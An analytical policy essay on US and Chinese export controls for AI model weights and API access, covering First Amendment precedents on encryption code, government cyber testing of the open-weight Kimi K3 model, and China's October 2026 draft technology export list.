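Chip controls can also slow foreign developers whose models fall outside American rules, and limit how widely they can run those models. But the controls do not stop anyone from sending a finished model abroad, and they are a poor guide to what a model can do, because the same chips can train a weather-forecasting model or a hacking agent.

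Removing 4E091 therefore left BIS with no list entry written for the weights of a frontier model, although it restricts the rental of about 760 chips to a Chinese company and such a model takes far more computing power to train. American developers are unlikely to sell these weights to China, and BIS could try to stop a particular sale with an is-informed letter or under its end-use rules. Theft is a more realistic danger, and the Diffusion Rule's security conditions for storing weights abroad would have helped protect against it. Losing those conditions may matter more than losing the threshold.

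## Encryption controls and free-speech limits on licensing code

If BIS replaced 4E091 with an entry that covered weights a developer wanted to publish, the developer would probably argue that the licence requirement violated its First Amendment right to free speech. ECRA blocks most other court challenges to export controls, so a First Amendment challenge matters more here than in other areas of regulation. The main precedents concern encryption software, which the government licensed as a munition until 1996.

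### The end of most encryption licensing

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department controlled exports of encryption software under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules for weapons, because foreign armies and terrorists could use it to hide messages from American intelligence. Companies could easily export only weak versions. The usual limit for mass-market products was a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted with such a key in eight days by trying one value after another on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Americans could buy products with 128-bit keys, which have 2<sup>88</sup> times as many possible values.

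President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996, but exporters still needed licences. Commerce treated encryption more strictly than other software. Posting encryption software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export, and the usual exclusion for published software did not apply. The same source code could be exported without a licence in a printed book but not on a floppy disk.

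In January 2000 the Commerce Department exempted publicly available encryption source code, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The department also let companies sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review.

The remaining rules are mostly paperwork. Unpublished encryption products still have their own entries on the control list, including 5D002 for software, but License Exception ENC covers most exports outside the most heavily sanctioned countries. BIS reviews some products first, and sales of certain advanced ones to foreign governments still need a licence. Published source code is outside the EAR, but anyone publishing "non-standard" cryptography, roughly a proprietary method that no standards body has adopted, must notify BIS and the NSA. Published object code is outside the EAR only if the matching source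 code is also public.

### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

The engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about exporting Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. Officials let him export the book but decided that a disk containing the source code printed in the book was a munition. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington upheld the decision. He assumed that code could be speech but found that the government was restricting the disk because of what it could do, regardless of the ideas it contained. He also declined to question the government's view of the danger to national security. The appeals court sent the case back the next year because the Commerce Department had taken over the rules, so the appeals court never ruled on Karn's free-speech claim.

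Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the licensing rules got further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a plain-English version of it, and even an academic paper about the method, though it dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the Northern District of California held that the department's licensing rules were unconstitutional. In 1997 she held the same of the Commerce Department's rules.

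Two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that encryption source code can be expression. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code is different because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. Fletcher answered that a text can have a function and still be expression. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who export such code want to encrypt messages, not discuss the code.

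The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she expressed no opinion on object code. Her opinion stood for less than five months before the full Ninth Circuit granted the government's request for a rehearing and withdrew it (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place because Commerce relaxed the rules first. LinuxSecurity's *Cold War encryption laws stand but not as firmly* reports that Patel dismissed the case in October 2003 after the government said it would stop enforcing parts of the regulations. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a critical blog post, describes a strategy of loosening the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. Fletcher's opinion binds no court, though judges still cite it.

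The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which most people also can't read. But it applied intermediate scrutiny to the export rules, which requires a rule to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without restricting much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules met that test, so no appellate ruling against the encryption controls remains in force.

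Courts can uphold restrictions on code even when they treat it as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated source and object code for unlocking DVDs as speech when programmers share it. But it upheld a law against distributing the program because Congress had aimed the law at what the code did.

### What courts require of a licensing scheme

A prior restraint stops speech before publication, whereas most laws on speech punish it afterwards. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional because the public may never see what officials suppressed, and because speakers censor themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing office.

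Courts recognize a narrow exception for national security. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. In *Bernstein*, the government didn't claim to meet Stewart's standard.

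A licensing scheme can also survive if it has strong enough procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court set these out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The Court required the board to decide within a short fixed period and required that film-makers have quick access to a judge. To suppress a film, the board also had to go to court itself and prove its case. Judges disagree about whether this last duty applies to every licensing scheme. The scheme must also set clear limits on officials' discretion.

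The encryption rules failed to adequately limit the government's power over licences. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and applicants could not challenge the decision in court.

The EAR still have the 90-day limit with the same gap, and applicants still cannot get ordinary judicial review. Lutnick's June letters set no deadline for deciding licence applications. If a court treated weights or API access as speech, the government would find that arrangement very hard to defend.

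### The gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. In 2013 the State Department told it to take down its plans for a plastic pistol, because posting them might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. The company sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, citing the government's national-security interest. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. The department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish.

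Several states sued to block publication of printable gun files. When export control of most civilian firearms moved to the Commerce Department in 2020, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made these files an exception to its rule that published material is not subject to export controls. BIS could make a similar exception for AI model weights, but courts have not settled whether the First Amendment allows it.

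New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to distribute such files to unlicensed people in the state, and Defense Distributed challenged that law too. In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Cheryl Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score. She wrote that a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine do something without communicating anything to anyone. Judges must therefore consider the code's form, purpose and use, who is sending it to whom, and what it communicates. The company listed its file types but didn't explain what the files did or expressed, and it turned down a chance to add those facts. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether gun files are speech.

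Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". They argue, correctly, that the appeals courts now disagree, since Junger would have found it harder to win under Krause's test.

### Are weights speech?

Model weights are further from ordinary speech than Snuffle was. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay about a 2024 California bill, argues that weights almost never express anyone's ideas because no human writes them and no human can read them. On this view, a safety law restricts weights because of what they do. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against First Amendment protection for weights.

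The fact that nobody reads model weights does not settle whether they are speech. A music file is also a long list of numbers that nobody writes by hand or reads, yet a ban on distributing a song would restrict speech. A better distinction is that a music file reproduces something particular that a person wanted to say, while the same weights can produce a poem, a tax form or an exploit, depending on what the user asks for.

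Another essay in Lawfare takes almost the opposite view. It argues that language models are models of expressive activity, so they have a claim to be "pure speech" and restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. That seems too strong, because the same file can also run a cyberattack. But courts give some protection to tools of expression. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, and a court might be equally suspicious of a rule that singled out one politically unpopular developer.

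Under the Third Circuit's test, First Amendment protection would depend largely on who publishes the weights and why. A university team that releases weights with a paper, so that others can study how the model represents grammar, is communicating with other researchers. It could support its case with the kind of expert statements that helped Bernstein. A company that posts weights for customers to run has a weaker claim. Most frontier releases probably resemble the company's, but a licensing rule broad enough to cover both would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

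### Publication, private transfer and API access

A ban on publishing weights carries the greatest constitutional risk. Calling it an export control wouldn't help much, because the Ninth Circuit found that cutting a speaker off from foreign readers burdens the speaker's own rights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models. The government would have the best chance of defending a rule limited to weights that had shown a specific dangerous capability in tests, because it could then argue that it was regulating their function.

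A licence requirement is easier to defend for private transfers than for publication. A developer that sends secret weights to a buyer in Singapore isn't communicating with the public, and the transaction looks much like the sale of a machine. The developer could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on selling pharmacy data. But the Third Circuit reads that case as being about viewpoint discrimination, which a neutral licence rule would avoid.

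*Bernstein* is less relevant to API access, where the dispute is about whether a model's answers are speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that they are. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that an answer is neither the user's speech nor the developer's. He accepts that the First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, to rules on tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

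Courts have said little so far about how free-speech protections apply to AI. The chatbot company Character.ai asked a Florida judge to dismiss a mother's lawsuit on free-speech grounds. The judge refused in 2025, but the case later settled, as TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) notes.

API controls are therefore easier to defend than publication bans in that they don't restrict the weights, but harder in that they interrupt far more ordinary language, including letters, essays and political argument. A ban limited to foreigners abroad would mostly affect people without First Amendment rights, but the June order also covered foreigners living in the United States, who do have them. A provider can block particular answers while leaving the rest of the service running, and under intermediate scrutiny the government would have to explain why that wasn't enough.

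### Two approaches to a licensing law

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, want frontier models to need government approval before release, somewhat as drugs and aircraft do. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine, like object code. They think it probably also protects a model's answers, as the user's speech.

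Even if a court protected the models themselves as speech, Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme to survive as an "administrative prior restraint", meaning one with procedures for applicants. Classifying AI research, by contrast, would in their view have to meet something like Stewart's standard. They think either policy would require a new law from Congress.

Their argument depends on reading more into *Bernstein* than the court decided. They say that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, but Judge Fletcher left the question open, and a later court, in *Corley*, treated object code as speech in some settings. Their view of answers also weakens their case for licensing API access, because refusing a license would then burden every user's protected speech. They are also too confident that an approval process would bring enough safeguards. The approval process in the encryption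 rules had a deadline and an internal appeal, and the rules still failed in court.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections, even though the legal status of weights is unclear. He does not predict how courts will classify them. If Congress followed *Freedman*, it would write clear criteria, set a firm deadline and give developers quick access to a judge. Those safeguards would be useful even if weights are not speech, because they would also fix much of what was wrong with the June order.

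The main difficulty is that film licensing is a poor model for frontier AI. A judge can watch a film in two hours, but reviewing a cyber rating would require expert evidence and probably a classified benchmark. Mistakes also do unequal harm, since a developer wrongly made to wait two months loses sales, but nobody can recall weights published because an agency missed its deadline. Procedural safeguards might also be insufficient if a court decided that weights were fully protected speech and that the government was restricting their content.

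Vagle's approach still seems the better starting point. American judges already handle classified evidence in criminal and surveillance cases, and Congress could let a judge extend the deadline when testing raised a serious concern. A single adverse ruling could invalidate a law that relied on weights not being speech.

### Did encryption controls fail because code can be copied?

The history of encryption in the 1990s partly supports the common view that export controls on software are futile because anyone can copy it. Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program, PGP, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and a three-year criminal investigation of him ended without charges. Supporters later exported the source code legally as printed books and scanned it into computers in Europe.

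But the controls had a large effect on ordinary products. For years, many people outside the United States used browsers with 40-bit keys, because that was what American companies could easily export. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it. The controls weakened the encryption most people used without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to get it. The government relaxed the controls partly because online shopping needed strong encryption, American companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, and the court cases added pressure.

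The point about copying also applies to published weights. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can reduce the risks of these models only at certain chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious one. PGP ran on a home computer, but the largest models need expensive chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems.

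Weights are also much harder to recreate than encryption programs. A good programmer could rebuild an encryption program from a published description, but rebuilding a frontier model means paying for another training run. Nobody could export the weights in printed books either, as was done with encryption code. At four characters per weight and 5,000 characters per page, a trillion-weight model would fill 800 million pages.

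The copying argument mostly fails for closed models, because users have nothing to copy unless someone steals the weights or distils the model from its answers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of Lutnick's order, whereas no official could have disabled copies of PGP. The commercial pressure is similar to that over encryption, though, because foreign customers can switch to Chinese models.

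## Kimi K3 and the release of open weights

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on July 16, 2026. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a popular ranking for front-end coding (writing the part of a website or app that users see). On July 27 Moonshot released the weights for anyone to download, modify and run (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026). After that, neither Moonshot nor any government could withdraw the model.

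### What the government testers found

UK AISI and CAISI published the results of their joint tests on July 23, four days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers fewer tests than usual because K3's hosting arrangements limited what the testers could run.

One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that OpenAI also used to test GPT-6 Astra. A model earns credit for partial progress, which might mean crashing the program, then reading and writing its memory at will, then diverting its execution. The last stage is running code of the attacker's choice, which gives the attacker control of the target. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had been the best open-weight model for hacking in June. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models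 by a wide margin* notes that neither model reached the last stage.

The other test was the 32-step simulated company network.

| Model | Full exploits (of 41 flaws) | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable US closed models | 20 on average | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack from start to finish in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained an attack route that its designers had built in.

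One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The exploit result is firmer because the gap between 0 of 41 and 20 of 41 is large. However, K3's overall cyber rating rests on that benchmark alone, so UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings. The results are also closer to a minimum than a maximum for K3's hacking ability, because anyone with the weights can now train it further on hacking.

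K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do, not what customers would get from them. That is the right comparison for a foreign intelligence service that might steal a model's weights. An ordinary criminal would be choosing between K3 and a public version of Fable 5 that blocks most hacking requests, and might well find K3 more useful even though it is the weaker model.

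### Would an American release need a licence?

If an American company had built K3, it could ordinarily have published the weights without seeking permission. Under the exclusion for published material, weights are not subject to the EAR once they are available to the public without limits on further distribution, and BIS does not require approval before publication.

The government chose this policy deliberately. In July 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, recommended against restricting open weights "at this time", according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It weighed the risks that open weights add, rather than the risks of AI in general, and advised the government to keep monitoring for unacceptable risks.

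The voluntary federal review excludes open models, apparently including American ones such as those from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI, as MacCarthy notes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), he argues for mandatory safety testing of every model, regardless of origin. Testing an open-weight model is most useful before release, when the developer can still decide to withhold the weights.

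The published exclusion doesn't necessarily cover all downloadable weights. Moonshot released K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and many other developers write their own terms. Requiring large hosting companies to pay a fee doesn't obviously restrict distribution, but banning recipients from passing the file to others does. A developer that approves each download may not have made the weights available to the public.

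Treating published and unpublished weights differently gives developers an incentive to skip foreign safety testing before release. If an American developer sends its weights to ten foreign laboratories for testing a month before release, it is exporting unpublished material and must check each recipient against the end-use rules. A developer that publishes its weights immediately, without this testing, does not have to make those checks.

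Private modifications also bring a model back under the EAR. If an American security firm downloads K3, trains it to write exploits and doesn't publish the result, the new version is an unpublished item in the United States. It could fall under 4D004, the entry for software modified to generate intrusion software. Publishing the new version would take it outside the EAR again.

### Could BIS stop a release with a letter?

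Moonshot announced K3 eleven days before publishing the weights. If an American company did the same, BIS would have time to send it an is-informed letter requiring a licence for any export of the model. Unpublished weights are subject to the EAR, and the military-intelligence rule lets BIS restrict particular exports without a public process. BIS could also argue that uploading the weights to a server abroad is an export that happens before the public can access them.

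The developer would have the better legal argument. It could post the weights on a server in the United States, which sends nothing abroad, and foreigners would then be downloading published material. BIS had to write exceptions to keep published encryption software and gun files under control, which it would hardly have needed if posting a file already required a licence. Without a similar exception for weights, BIS would be using a letter to try to control something that the regulations exclude.

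BIS could write that exception quickly, because ECRA exempts it from the usual requirement to take public comments first. The developer's main remaining defence would be the First Amendment.

A letter would probably work for a while even if it was legally weak. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties in June, and the company complied within hours. A large American developer would probably hold back its weights while its lawyers argued, but a small one might publish before BIS had heard of the model, and then a letter would be useless. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released a model through BitTorrent. Users of that system pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no single server to shut down.

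None of these measures would have stopped Moonshot from releasing K3's weights, because it made them in China. One US rule would have covered some foreign models trained on American chips, but it exempted open weights and has since been dropped. Only China's export controls could have prevented the weights from leaving the country.

### When foreigners sell the same thing

Export control officials call this problem foreign availability. If customers can get an equally good product from another country, a control costs domestic companies sales without keeping the product from anyone. According to ECRA, controls imposed by one country alone are less effective on items that are widely available from foreign sources. Before controlling an emerging technology, officials must also consider how far other countries have developed it.

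The EAR include a procedure for deciding whether an item controlled on national-security grounds has foreign availability. The foreign item must be comparable in quality, buyers must actually be able to get it from a source outside the United States, and there must be enough of it to make the control ineffective. Published weights easily pass the second and third tests because they can be downloaded any number of times. Comparable quality is much harder to judge because a general model's quality varies by task. K3 was at least comparable with Fable 5 at front-end coding but far behind the best American models at writing exploits.

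Cody's *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the June order controlling Claude was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. This is right about the flaws in the Amazon report, which the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify. It is much less convincing about Mythos 5, which had no open-weight equal. Comparable American models don't count as foreign availability, because Commerce could have restricted them too.

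For a service with safeguards, officials should compare the product that foreign customers can use with the best model those customers can download. By that standard, the release of K3's weights in July weakened the case for keeping ordinary foreign customers away from Fable 5, but it hardly changed the case for protecting the weights of Mythos 5.

### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". This requires finding something that the people who build or use these models need and can't easily copy. K3's history suggests some candidates, though people can get around controls on each of them to some extent.

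Training chips are the most promising target for export controls. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". US rules bar the sale of those chips to Chinese companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment and that Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation.

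If Kratsios is right, K3 is evidence that chip controls are weakly enforced, not that they are pointless. BIS's November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Thailand and restricts remote use by Chinese companies. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the administration to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers can send them. That could slow Moonshot's next model, but it would not affect copies of K3.

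A second possibility is to restrict the chips that run a model. Stored at four bits per weight, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so it needs at least ten Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. A laptop can't run it, but a criminal group could rent that many chips, and a Chinese company could run dozens of copies in a data centre that stays below the November rule's limit of about 760 chips. Controls on chips can limit how widely people use a published model, but they can't keep it from a determined attacker who needs only one copy.

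American developers can also make their models harder to distil. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Distillation probably isn't the whole explanation for K3. Because of the June controls, Fable 5 was available to the public for less than three weeks before K3's launch, so its answers could have helped only with the last part of K3's training. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at exploits. This is plausible, since a model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few examples to learn from. If so, Anthropic's safeguards protected the capability that officials cared about most, even though distillation transferred others.

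Requiring an export licence for the open weights themselves would be a poor means of control. An essay in Just Security argues that developers would have to verify the identity of everyone who downloaded the weights, which would end open access, and that the requirement would do little to prevent domestic misuse.

### How far open models are behind

The gap between open and closed models determines how long any restriction on a closed model stays useful. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models in mid-2026 matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

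The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The higher figure comes from the 32-step network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has many more of them.

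Those figures don't cover K3, and they predate the closed models released that autumn. K3 got six steps further into the network than GLM-5.2 had, only a month after GLM-5.2's release. But closed models improved much faster. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with K3's 32% in July, though Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. By December UK AISI had found that Astra could take over a hardened network every time, whereas K3 had taken over a weak one once in ten attempts. The gap in ability at the end of 2026 is probably wider than the June estimate suggests.

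With a gap of four to seven months, an open model would have caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, between August and November. UK AISI warned against assuming that open developers would repeat so large a jump on schedule. In October, Moonshot chose not to try. It said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It planned to publish the weights by November 4.

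Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim still allows it to publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones already are. Removing hacking data is only a partial safeguard, because finding software flaws is close to ordinary programming and anyone with the weights can train the model on that data, though doing that well takes skill and computing power that many attackers lack.

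### Does denial help Chinese developers?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that denying American technology to rivals has backfired. In their account, chip controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient systems, and foreign customers learned from the June order that they could lose access to American models overnight. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

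The evidence for lost trust is good. Singapore's national model now builds on Alibaba's Qwen, for example, and the Japanese company Sakana advertises a model "without the risk of export controls". But Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order affected its marketing at most. Much of the rise on OpenRouter came before June, and price is an obvious alternative explanation. UK AISI found that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

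It is also hard to show that chip controls helped Chinese developers overall. Chinese models caught up while the controls were in force, but they might have caught up faster with more chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, although they didn't stop DeepSeek from producing highly competitive models. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines, which could spread it far beyond Moonshot's. So chip controls may both slow Chinese developers and give them a reason to publish weights, which would make a dangerous capability harder to contain.

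The best case for denial is that it gives defenders time. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Another essay in Just Security says that export controls "may buy time", though it questions whether they can decide who leads in AI. In four months, a software maker can use a closed model to find and fix many flaws before attackers have an equally good open one. But that isn't enough time to replace a hospital's old equipment, and Moonshot reasonably argues that open models help more organisations check neglected older systems.

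The value of the delay depends on who can use it. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders in many countries without any export order, but Commerce's June order left allied and even American defenders without Mythos 5. If a lead lasts only four to seven months, a government that wants to restrict a model should have its list of trusted defenders ready on the first day.

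## China's draft export list and the European and British lists

Less than three months after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, China proposed export controls on models of that size. On October 16, 2026, two ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The European Union and Britain also have export control lists, but neither has an entry specifically for model weights.

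### A draft list and a duty already in force

China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology invited comments on the draft list until November 15 and ordered companies to register before exporting anything on it. The registration requirement began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final list takes effect. The announcement sets no date for the final list, so the requirement did not end with the comment period.

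A company must register in four situations:

- It transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses a listed technology for use abroad.
- The technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
- The Ministry of Commerce specifically tells it to register.

Exports that a company had started but not finished by October 16 also count. The company reports who is receiving the technology, where, for what use and at what price. It must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, republished by the news site Wallstreetcn (2026).

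Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) points out that registration is not a licence. The announcement includes no procedure for refusing a registration. The duty to register covers all 40 technologies, even the 14 that the ministries intend to ban. For now, a company could apparently register an export of one of those 14 and go ahead, though doing so would be risky.

The third situation closely matches the case of Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent. The company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion or more. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus said the deal was off. Rong (2026) argues in *No Escape: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* that the affair pushed the government to write down in advance which technologies it wanted to keep.

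DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, registered within a week of the announcement and went ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. MiniMax also told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered. According to Token Runner, the ministries had published neither an amended draft nor a final list by October 28. Yuyuan Tantian says companies now mainly want to know whether clearer operating instructions will follow.

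### Three tests for models

The ministries would restrict exports of a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests. Translated closely from the Chinese wording that Rong and Token Runner give, they are:

- "computation ≥10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations";
- "parameters ≥2 trillion", parameters being roughly the same thing as weights;
- capability that "reaches a globally leading level", which a note to the draft defines as the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

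The first figure is the one BIS used in the AI Diffusion Rule. The second covers some models that the first would miss, because only active weights count towards training compute. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion weights, uses 60 billion of them for each token, and learns from 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (6 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.44 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

That is about a seventh of the compute threshold, but the model is well over the parameter limit. The draft names no models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). A developer could stay under the parameter limit by building a slightly smaller model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, yet Rong places it in the world's top ten.

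The third test would cover such a model, and unlike a fixed compute threshold, it doesn't go out of date as the field advances. But a model can move in or out of the top ten without changing. If American companies released a dozen better models in a month, China's best model could become free to export. The result also depends on which evaluations count as mainstream. Kimi K3, for instance, was among the best models at front-end coding but far behind the leaders at writing exploits. None of the three tests measures what a model can do in hacking or biology.

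The draft also has two entries that depend on training data. The ministries would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, and would restrict those trained on "important data". Both are Chinese legal categories for data that bears on national security, and core data is the more sensitive. Yuyuan Tantian explains that a model's size makes no difference under these entries. This is reasonable because models can memorise parts of their training data, so a small model trained on secret records of a power grid could reveal more about the grid than a huge general one.

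### Agents and hacking tools

Rong lists three tests for agents, and an agent that meets any one of them would need an export licence:

- It can break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the job and at least 90% success on the subtasks.
- It can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, finish in no more than twice the time a single agent would need, and keep the agents at least 85% consistent.
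- It can use at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeed at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

The first test is less demanding than it looks, because an agent that succeeds at each subtask 90% of the time completes a chain of 20 in only about 12% of attempts if failures are independent (0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12). The percentages also mean little without a standard set of tasks, since an agent might score 95% at booking hotels and 40% at repairing software. The second test depends as much on the surrounding software as on the model. When GPT-6 Astra attacked a browser in OpenAI's tests, it had up to 64 subordinate agents, which would meet the number in this test, but the same model would fall short if the software capped it at 59.

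Another set of conditions covers agents that make fast decisions in changing situations. An agent has to meet all of them, including responding within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units and outplaying 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks. Rong thinks these conditions are meant for military technology but could also cover the systems that Tencent and NetEase built to play strategy games.

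The ministries would ban exports of an agent outright if it meets the performance tests and is specially or mainly for use in defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Unlike American end-use controls, which depend on what the foreign recipient will do with an item, this ban depends on the agent's use within China. This is presumably because a foreigner who could study an agent that protects Chinese government networks would learn how to get past it.

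Two entries on China's draft list cover hacking. The ministries would ban exports of technology for "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation" and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The second entry makes China's list broader in this respect than the US entries on intrusion software, which do not cover finding flaws. The ministry says it fears that criminals or other non-state groups could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure.

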